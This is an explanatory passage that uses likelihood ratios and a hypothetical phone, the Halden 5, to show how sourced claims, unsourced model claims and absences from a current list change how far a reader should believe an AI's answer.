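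When an answer comes with a source, the reader can judge the source instead of relying on the model's memory. Suppose that 99% of released phones have a page on the manufacturer's website, and that 1% of nonexistent ones appear to have one, because of fakes or cancelled launches. Finding a page for the rumoured Halden 5 would then have a likelihood ratio of 99, and would raise a customer's estimate of the chance that the phone exists from 10% to 92%. The model's unsourced claim that a post-cutoff phone exists raised the same estimate only to 18%.

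The customer has to open the page to get this benefit. A link gives a possible source for a claim, but the model may have misread the page or answered from memory, as when Gemini gave an outdated answer and cited the White House.

Denials are harder to support, because nobody publishes a page saying that a phone doesn't exist. The best substitute is a complete and current list, such as the manufacturer's own range. If that list includes 98% of the phones on sale, the Halden 5 is about 50 times more likely to be missing from it if the phone doesn't exist than if it does. Its absence would then raise a 10% chance that there is no such phone to 85%. A list from June would be no evidence about an October launch.
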